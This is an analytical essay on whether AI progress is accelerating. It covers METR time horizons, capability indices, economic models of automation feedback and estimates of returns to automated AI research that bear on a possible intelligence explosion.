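Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, whereas beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore requires much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of four minutes, and GPT-5 had passed two hours by August 2025. Models got through the easier range below 30 minutes between those dates, which may explain some of the faster growth in those years but can't explain fast growth since then.

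### One rate, two rates or continuous acceleration

METR reports that an exponential curve fitted the time horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. But most of the evidence for a speed-up has appeared since then.

A rough calculation shows that a single seven-month doubling time no longer fits the data. Growth at that rate from GPT-4's four minutes in March 2023 would give a horizon of about five hours in November 2026, but the figure was about 40 hours. The horizon doubled about every 5.7 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and about every 3.6 months between GPT-5 and the best models of November 2026. If the 40 hours should be 20, the second doubling time becomes 4.8 months, which is still shorter than 5.7. However, the latest horizon comes from a different set of tasks, so some of the apparent speed-up could again be due to the tasks.

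It is much harder to tell whether growth has moved to a new, constant rate or is still accelerating. Suppose the doubling time is now 3.6 months. The table compares growth if the doubling time stays constant with growth if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Time from now | Doubling time stays at 3.6 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10-fold | 14-fold |
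| 2 years | 100-fold | 1,400-fold |
| 3 years | 1,000-fold | infinite |

After one year, the two forecasts differ by less than the usual uncertainty about a single model's horizon. The difference would be obvious after two years, provided METR still had tasks long enough to measure it. The existing data favour some kind of acceleration over one steady exponential, but they fit a single step up in the growth rate as well as they fit continuous acceleration.

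### Capability indices

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests into a single score. Nguyen and Fithian explain that it uses the same family of statistical methods as METR but doesn't convert ability into the time tasks take humans. It can therefore cover more kinds of test, but a point on the scale has no everyday meaning. As with Elo ratings in chess, gaining the same number of points each year is the natural counterpart of exponential growth. A growth step would appear as a bend from one straight line to a steeper one.

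Anthropic uses its own version of this index internally. METR examined it, along with much confidential data, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives a longer baseline, from March 2024 to October 2025, and a range of about 1.3 to 3 times for the speedup.

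The twofold figure agrees well with METR's horizons, whose doubling time has fallen from 7 months to 3.6. But Mowshowitz concedes that, judging by public models alone, scores could have jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise risen at the old pace. He thinks scores from unreleased models make this unlikely. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the published points and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits them well. That would be a growth step, with a smaller lasting speed-up than METR's central estimate.

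### Progress on ordinary work

Tests of this kind favour tasks whose results a computer can check, but research also requires judgement about which questions to pursue. METR's November update included some work that needs this judgement, and the results were worse. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations for METR to use, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. The staff did see improvement. Faisal reports that every model had been clearly below the required standard a year earlier, while Claude Opus 5.5 was now just above it.

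The gap is larger for the jobs that AI companies give their own models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons on real work. Faisal reports Naam's estimates as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's tests for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations implied.

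A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, but a widening one would mean that METR's chart overstates the acceleration that matters for research. A few months of data from one company aren't enough to show whether the gap is widening. Employees may also assign harder jobs as models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate even if the models were getting better quickly.

### Infinite horizons and *AI 2027*

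Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* why some people expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially whatever happens to investment. To finish a task of several weeks, an AI must be able to plan and correct its own mistakes. Those skills should also let it manage tasks of several months, so each doubling should be easier than the last.

A system that never failed would have an infinite time horizon. METR bases each task's length on how long it took people who completed it, so an AI could reach an infinite horizon by being able to do everything those people did, without being any more intelligent than they are.

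This doesn't show when acceleration will start, or even that it must. If an AI has a constant chance of a fatal mistake in each hour of work, halving that chance doubles its horizon. If the error rate halved every seven months, the horizon would therefore keep growing exponentially, and the error rate would never reach zero. The horizon could become infinite by a particular date only if the error rate reached zero by then.

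The assumption played a large part in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. Their forecast gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling of the horizon would take 10% less time than the one before.

The blogger titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025) that this curve had little support in the data and that its assumptions nearly guaranteed an early date. For example, if the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whether it starts at one hour or one second. AI's current abilities therefore have almost no influence on the predicted date.

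Eli Lifland, a co-author of the forecast, accepted some of the technical criticisms but defended the reasons for expecting acceleration. In December 2025 his team released a new model whose forecast for full coding automation was years later than the original. The new model still allowed each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last.

Measured task lengths have fallen short of *AI 2027*'s original curve. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a discussion on LessWrong, gives GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes in August 2025, and a commenter there pointed out that the scenario's accelerating line reached four hours by the end of that year. Naam calculates that the scenario overstates 80% horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google by a factor of more than 100.

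Forecasts based on steady growth have also been wrong, but they were too low. In January 2026, Cotra expected the best 50% horizon to be 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By November it was about 40 hours. Mowshowitz notes that if METR is right that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, the speed-up came several months earlier than in *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* may have been too optimistic about the tasks AI could do and too cautious about how soon AI would speed up research.

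### Did computing power cause the speed-up?

If more money caused the faster growth, computing power should have grown faster too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker examined the link between computing power and time horizons in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which Tadepalli cites on how much of the trend comes from computing power and how much from better software. In their model, horizons depend on training compute and algorithms, and researchers need compute to find better algorithms. They concluded that the growth rates of horizons and compute must be proportional, since both had been constant from 2019 to 2025. In this model, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

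By the same rule, for horizons to double almost twice as often, compute must too. The compute used in notable training runs had been growing about 4.5-fold a year, so it would have had to grow about 19-fold a year. None of the spending or chip figures in the previous section is close to that rate. But the rule leaves out research done by AI, so it may no longer apply.

Labs can also move computing power to a more productive use. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Suppose a lab raises reinforcement learning's share of its training compute from 1% to 50%. Reinforcement learning then gets 50 times as much compute, on top of any growth in the total, but its share can only double once more. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down, as it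 did in genome sequencing after the switch to new machines.

This explanation fits the pattern of results, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and models have improved most on those tasks. It fits the timing less well. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, observed that large increases in reinforcement learning had produced no very large jumps by August 2025. He estimated that horizons were doubling every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, so progress was perhaps 50% faster than its long-run pace.

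### Did AI speed up its own research?

METR thinks AI's help with research is now the main cause of faster progress at Anthropic. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, summarises METR's view as being that progress may have begun to speed up for several reasons, but automation is probably the large majority of why it remains fast. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

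Cotra works out how much AI would have to help for this to be true. Progress comes from both better algorithms and larger training runs. If each normally contributes half and training runs keep growing at their old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. (Her own estimate, which allows for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, is two to three times.) Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so discovering things two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten times as much labour.

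Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12-fold from their internal models. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own estimate, but both numbers are weak evidence. Hers assumes that AI caused the doubling, and Anthropic's rests on informal impressions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculated that, if the code was of similar quality, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

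Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview that The News International covered in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

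The two statements can both be true. Like the chip makers, a lab may need more and more research effort just to maintain its pace, and AI could supply much of that effort without the index showing any acceleration. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer results than those in the October report. By the lab's account, extra resources made Argon better than the trend predicted. But one model above the trend could be a single jump, and only results from later models can show whether the trend has become steeper.

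## An economic model in which AI output pays for AI research

Test scores can't yet show whether the recent speed-up is a single step or the start of lasting acceleration. In May 2026, Davidson and colleagues took another approach, using a model of a whole economy to estimate the strength of each feedback loop and add them up. In the model, AI does a share of the research and a share of all other work, and the extra output pays for more machines.

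### Adding up the loops

All the loops in the model increase AI labour, the amount of work that AI systems can do. AI labour depends on how efficient the software is, how much computing power a dollar of chips provides, and how many dollars' worth of chips there are. A 1% rise in any of these raises AI labour by 1%.

In the simplest version, the stock of chips is fixed and AI does all the research on software. If AI labour rises by 1%, so does research effort. With β = 1, that eventually makes software 1% better than it would have been, which raises AI labour by another 1%. This is just enough to sustain the loop, so growth is exponential. If β is higher, diminishing returns make growth slow towards zero.

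Adding chip research makes accelerating growth easier to reach because progress in each field speeds up the other. Better software provides more AI labour for designing chips, and better chips run more AI that can improve software. Suppose AI does 40% of software research, where β is 1, and 15% of chip research, where β is 0.2. A 1% rise in AI labour then leads to a further rise of 0.4% through software and 0.75% through chips. The total of 1.15% is larger than the original 1%, so growth accelerates, which neither field would achieve alone.

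Investment creates another feedback loop, because when AI helps produce goods and services, the economy can invest the extra output in chips and other machines. This loop is weak in an ordinary economy because investment adds machines but not workers, so each new machine adds less output than the last. Once AI can do some of the workers' tasks, investment also increases the supply of labour, as births did in Kremer's population loop.

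Growth in the model accelerates without limit if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of human work that AI has taken over in one part of the economy, and each β measures diminishing returns in one field of research. The terms give the percentage by which AI labour eventually rises, through each route, after an initial 1% rise:

- f_Y is the route through production. AI makes more goods and services, and the economy invests part of them in more machines.
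- f_S/β_S is the route through software research.
- f_H/β_H is the route through research on chips (hardware).
- f_A/((1−α)β_A) is the route through all other research, which raises output and so pays for more machines. Here 1−α is the share of income that goes to workers. With a labour share of 0.6, a 1% improvement in general technology eventually raises output by about 1.7%, because some of the extra output buys machinery that raises output again.

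The sum is the test that Cunningham and colleagues proposed, whether a 1% improvement makes progress more than 1% faster, split into its parts.

Davidson and colleagues take β_H = 0.2 and β_A = 3.1 from Bloom and colleagues, and β_S = 1 from a 2024 study of progress in language models. The table gives the resulting thresholds. The rows for production follow from the same condition.

| Where AI takes over work | Share of tasks at which growth starts to accelerate |
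|---|---|
| Everywhere equally | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 17% |
| Chip research only | 20% |
| Production and general research, but not software or chips | 65% |
| Software research only | borderline even at 100% |
| Production only | borderline even at 100% |

Chip research matters most because its returns have diminished slowly. The economic loop makes a smaller difference, lowering the threshold from 17% to 13%. Without any automation of software or chip research, AI would have to do about two-thirds of everything else for growth to become faster than exponential. If machines did all production but no research, they could build copies of themselves at a steady rate, so growth would be only exponential.

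AI can also raise growth considerably without reaching the threshold. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate. A rough calculation from the condition suggests that, if the human population grows steadily, automating 4% of tasks raises long-run growth by about 40% and automating 12% multiplies it about ninefold. Below 13%, the economy settles at a faster exponential rate, which is a growth step.

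### A singularity in six years

Davidson and colleagues also simulated a case in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. When the simulation started from recent trends in AI progress, output became infinite within six years.

In the condition for faster-than-exponential growth, software research contributes 1 to the sum, chip research 0.25, production 0.05 and other research about 0.03. The total is 1.33, so growth is faster than exponential, but software alone would give only exponential growth. The contributions that raise the sum above 1 require new machines, which take time to build.

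The condition leaves out construction times. If each round of investment takes two years, only three rounds fit into six years, and Ord's limit on generation times applies. The six-year figure is therefore better evidence that modest automation outside software could matter a great deal than that a singularity could happen so soon.

The result also depends heavily on β_S being close to 1. A somewhat lower value would let software research accelerate on its own, while a somewhat higher one would require the slower loops to contribute more to reach the threshold. At β_S = 1.5, the sum in the simulated case falls to 0.99, just below the threshold.

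Davidson and colleagues call their result "a statement about possibility" and note that if the sum is only just above the threshold of 1, output might take many decades to become infinite.

### Extra output and shifted money

The condition doesn't depend on the share of output that the economy invests. If enthusiastic investors shift a larger share of output to chips, purchases jump, but once the share stops rising, purchases grow only as fast as output. In the economic loop of Davidson and colleagues, AI increases output, so even a constant share buys more chips every year.

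Most of the money in the present AI boom has been moved from other uses. It may bring forward the date when AI does enough work to pass the threshold, but it can't sustain acceleration after that unless it leads to extra output.

An earlier model helps separate the two effects. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long the move from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them would take. His best guess was that it would require 10,000 times as much effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power.

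He first calculated how fast people would get there if AI did no useful work. Effective compute in the largest training run would grow about fivefold a year at first, partly because developers would use a growing share of the world's AI chips for that run. Once that share could not rise further, growth would slow to about 2.5-fold a year.

| Version of the model | Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
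|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple calculation | 8 |
| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
| AI also automates research and other work | 5 |
| The same, allowing for uncertainty about every input | 3 (median) |

The fall from 12 years to 5 is the most useful comparison, because both versions use Davidson's best guesses. Rising investment alone closes the gap, though at a slowing pace, and automation more than doubles the average speed. The median across his simulations is below 5 years, mainly because some combinations of inputs make the gap smaller or AI research easier to automate. In 10% of the simulations the transition took less than ten months, and in another 10% it took more than 12 years. Davidson also left out delays between developing an AI and putting it to work.

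### GATE

Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), comes closer to a pure funding loop. A planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary machinery, chips, and research on chips and software. More computing power lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and so pays for further investment. AI speeds up research only by raising the output that funds it, so in this model software can't improve explosively while the economy grows at its usual pace.

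GATE makes rapid expansion expensive. Adding an amount I to a stock of machines K costs

I + a·I²/(2K)

where a is roughly the number of years in which the economy could double the stock without serious extra cost. If a is 1, adding 10% in a year costs 5% more than the machines themselves, and doubling the stock in a year costs 50% more.

World output still grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). The paper defines explosive growth by its speed, as growth of more than 30% a year, which requires automating roughly 50% to 70% of tasks. As automation nears completion, GATE moves towards a state in which output is proportional to the stock of machines and AI labour, which by itself gives exponential growth. Much of the explosion in GATE could therefore be a very large step up in the growth rate.

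The planner's spending is much less realistic. In the simulations that Potlogea and Ho report, the best investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so the planner gains by spending enormous sums to bring full automation forward. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement of the model, adds that much of the money comes out of conventional investment at first, before AI produces much of value. Extra output takes over as the source of funding later.

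Real investors don't know that AI will eventually be able to do every task, and they can't capture all the benefits of research. When Potlogea and Ho allowed for both, initial investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above actual spending. They could not fully explain the gap and took it partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI. The gap is also evidence that GATE overstates how strongly investment responds. Potlogea and Ho considered its default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

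With a third obstacle added, that workers can't move to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones, growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated. Potlogea and Ho conclude that people shouldn't be confident either that explosive growth will happen or that it won't.

### Weak links

The 13% threshold depends on Davidson and colleagues' assumption that doing more of one task can make up for doing too little of another, which economists dispute. A car maker with unlimited free tyres still can't build more cars than it has engines, and much of the economy may work the same way. The condition has no term for such bottlenecks, but Benjamin Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a field of research depends on how strong they are, as well as on how many tasks AI does and how productive it is at them.

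Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the scarce tasks weak links. They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of all costs. Output would be multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 1, as Davidson and colleagues assume, the gain is infinite. Below 1, it is finite however good the machines are.

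| σ | All software tasks (2% of costs) | Half of all paid work (a third of costs) | 95% of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 0.9% gain | 19% gain | 3.6 times the output |
| 0.5 | 2% gain | 50% gain | 20 times |
| 0.61 (GATE's default) | 3% gain | 87% gain | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 6% gain | 3.4 times the output | 8,000 times |

The middle column is their example of AI doing all the cognitive work in the economy. At σ = 0.3, even infinite skill at a third of all work would add less than a fifth to output. GATE also includes weak links, but milder ones, which helps explain its much faster growth.

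In their preliminary draft of March 2026, Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. They consider two main cases. If machines keep improving as fast as they have in American business generally, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their old trend. If all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and incomes become infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

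The cases differ mainly in how quickly returns diminish. In terms of the research equation, β for machine productivity is about 0.7 in the business case and 0.3 in the computer case, which is close to the 0.2 that Davidson and colleagues use for chips. So even with similarly favourable returns, weak links can delay a singularity by decades, as long as AI only continues the automation of the past.

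Critics reject that last assumption. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Charles Jones, reports that in a version of the paper available in July, growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement to whether bottlenecks seriously constrain growth.

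The historical estimates are also fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they call heroic. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers in American business. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

### Whether automation can keep up

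Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter. Their answer is that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

Speed matters because a task loses importance as it becomes cheap. Suppose AI does tasks that account for 20% of costs, above the 13% threshold, and σ is 0.5. If AI's output on those tasks grows tenfold relative to everyone else's output, their share of costs falls to about 2.4%. The growth in AI's output therefore weakens the loop, and only newly automated tasks can bring the share back up.

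According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of tasks that machines do in American business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, while capital owners' share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. Without new automation after 1950, capital's share would have fallen to almost nothing, and at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

So automation has kept pace with cheaper machines for 70 years, which supports Davidson and colleagues, but the economy was growing steadily over that period. If AI labour doubled every few months, AI would have to take over new tasks far more quickly than machines did in the past, including tasks that involve buildings, patients or courtrooms. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

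The objection is weaker for AI research than for the whole economy. An intelligence explosion needs only enough progress on the tasks that limit software, chips and chip factories, not cheaper haircuts or faster home repairs. But the economic loop needs the wider economy to grow, so weak links there would reduce the money available for AI even if research went well.

### Three loops with different delays

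Computing power could also grow without a loop through the whole economy. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides AI development into software, chip technology and chip production. In the chip production loop, robots build factories, which make the chips needed to run the robots.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
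|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | about 50% | a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | about 65% | a millionfold |
| Chip production | years to build new factories | about 80% | 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

These chances are for each loop alone, after AI has taken over all the work in it, and exclude regulation and conflict. The chance of acceleration is about 75% if software and chip technology run together, and about 90% if production is included too. Forethought describes the figures as very rough. They also do not independently support the economic model, since Davidson works at Forethought and co-wrote the study behind its central estimate for software.

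The loops that are most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots if they have enough raw materials, so production can grow exponentially without any new ideas, and any improvement in the robots' design makes that growth accelerate. Software has less certain returns, but AI will probably automate it first, because the work is entirely virtual and the labs can collect the data themselves.

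Long construction times can greatly slow a loop without stopping it. Suppose a robot economy could double every year if new factories started work the moment someone paid for them. If each factory took two years to build, the economy would instead double every two years, growing 32-fold over a decade rather than about a thousandfold.

Forethought considers it fairly plausible that the software loop is too weak to accelerate on its own. Progress would then start at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speed up only as AI and robots expanded the chip industry. In another of its scenarios, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then progress slows and accelerates again only after years of industrial growth. Money would matter most in these slower cases, because someone would have to pay for the first factories before the output of their robots could pay for more.

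## Automated AI research when funding stays fixed

Building factories and chips costs money, but improving software may not. Suppose AI learns to do every part of AI research, and nobody adds money, chips or people after that. If progress could still accelerate, an intelligence explosion wouldn't need a funding loop.

### More researchers from the same chips

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that automating AI research could cause an intelligence explosion even if funding stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. Research effort therefore rises by 1% for each 1% improvement in the technology, so ε is 1. The condition for acceleration, λε > β, becomes λ > β, or r > 1.

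In the funding loop, ε depends on how investors react to progress. When funding stays fixed, ε = 1 follows from arithmetic, at least while progress means running the same AI more cheaply. Chan and colleagues point out that ε = 1 is only an assumption if AI instead becomes more capable, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a better researcher is worth. The true value could be higher, since even many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

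Eth and Davidson illustrate the condition with an AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two such AIs, and later four. The table adds the value of r for each case.

| Papers needed for each doubling | r | Months each doubling takes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18... | 0.63 | 2, 3, 4.5... | progress slows |
| 2, 4, 8... | 1 | 2, 2, 2... | exponential growth |
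| 2, 3, 4.5... | 1.7 | 2, 1.5, 1.1... | infinite after 8 months |

Improvements get harder to find in every row. Progress accelerates only in the last one, where the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

Progress could be rapid for a while even if r is below 1. If efficiency is doubling every month when AI takes over the research and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in the first year.

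Such a fast start is possible because the workforce might suddenly become enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and that an AI needs about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI needs no more computation than today's systems. Forethought warns that the first such systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

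Freezing the stock of chips also removes a source of progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from using more computing power. On that assumption, software would have to improve twice as fast to keep AI progressing at its old pace.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort. If efficiency has doubled 13 times while effort has doubled 10 times, r is about 1.3. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured efficiency by the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard, and effort by the number of published papers.

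Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, so only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. Tadepalli also lists an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if r stayed at these levels and nothing else held research back. They average the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so the second takes 3.4 months and the ninth about two weeks. After about 17 months, software is improving ten times as fast as at the start.

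A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. Even with r unchanged, a lower λ would delay the acceleration, because the speed depends on the difference between λ and β. The tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months if λ were 1, and about 44 months if it were 0.5. These times may be too long, though, because the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any sudden jump in the size of the workforce.

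Counting papers is also a crude way to measure research effort. Language models rely on a technique called residual connections, which came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the research behind these models. Ho and Whitfill think including more academic research might raise r, because academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort at the companies.

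A different problem could make the estimate of r too high. Computing power grew quickly during the years studied, and some software improvements work much better at large scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves far more computing in large training runs than in small ones. If computing power had stayed fixed, researchers might have gained less from the same ideas.

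Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, based on OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold. If computing gets two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, effort grew 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency grew about threefold, so r is about 0.96. A reasonable change of method therefore moves r from above the threshold to just below it.

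The research equation may also fail at such speeds. Economists developed it for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year. It implies that infinitely many researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes, but they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

### Whether experiments would run out of computing power

Automated researchers need chips for their experiments as well as for their own thinking. If the stock of chips is fixed, adding researchers leaves each one with less computing power to test ideas.

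In the simplest version of this objection, computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort and labour for one-third. Doubling the workforce then raises effort by only 26%. The effective ε falls from 1 to one-third, so progress accelerates only if r is above 3. None of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r is that high.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tries to measure how well labour can replace computing power, using data on staff, pay and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As in the previous section, σ measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, researchers can compensate for scarce computing, for example by designing experiments more carefully, and r > 1 is enough for an explosion. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires a negative β,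 meaning that ideas become easier to find. But with a negative β, a fixed team of humans could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

They estimated σ in two ways and got 2.58 and −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

The results differ because the two methods define a unit of computing differently. The price of a calculation fell sharply relative to researchers' pay, and labs spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. If a unit is a fixed number of calculations, labs were shifting towards the input that was getting cheaper, which suggests that computing can replace labour. But the models were also growing, so an experiment nearly as large as the latest model became more expensive relative to pay.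 If a unit is one such experiment, labs were spending a growing share of their budgets on computing even as its price rose, which suggests that they couldn't easily replace it with labour.

The data are too weak to show which method is right. They contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had only one figure for how labs divide their computing, a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year, which makes the number of large experiments a lab could run constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data, but if its method described research correctly, taking the size of training runs into account shouldn't have changed the answer.

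More efficient software may not remove the bottleneck on experiments. It reduces the compute each experiment needs, but labs can use the same efficiency to train a more powerful model, which needs more demanding experiments. Labs could also learn from smaller experiments. If a test a thousandth of the size were just as informative, they could run a thousand times as many. But that would be a one-off gain. For research to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests.

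Progress could still speed up a great deal before computing power became a hard limit. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case in which σ is about 0.83. Unlimited AI labour would then make software progress about 30 times as fast, fitting ten years of progress into four months. Diminishing returns would eventually slow progress again, so the acceleration wouldn't last, but it would count as an explosion if the term is defined by speed. If σ were 0.5, and labour and computing power initially mattered equally, unlimited labour would only double the pace.

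Ho and Whitfill suggest settling the dispute with experiments. For example, a lab could give researchers computing budgets of random sizes and compare how much they discover.

### Capability and efficiency

In Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, an explosion occurs only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research that a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. The model doesn't assume that AI ever does all of the research.

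If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require people limit research output. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, unlimited AI labour on half of all tasks would raise output about sixfold, and on three-quarters of them about 35-fold. Further gains would require automating more tasks. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips must cover all of it, so the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

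Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each. Like r, it must be above 1 for acceleration.

For efficiency, the model compares the yearly gain in the efficiency of running or training AI at a given level of performance, about 2.5-fold, with the yearly growth of research staff at leading labs, about 2.4-fold. This gives a return of 1.07, meaning that each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to sustain the loop.

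Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which had been doubling every 131 days, and attributes just under half of that growth to software. Judging by the lengths of METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. The resulting return is 3.45, well above the threshold.

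Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different combinations of plausible inputs, and an explosion occurred in 49% of them. That share depends on the input ranges Tadepalli chose, so it is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

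The finding that efficiency is the tighter limit looks fairly robust. AI may be improving more slowly at real research than on METR's tests, but the return on capability would have to fall by more than two-thirds to drop below the return on efficiency.

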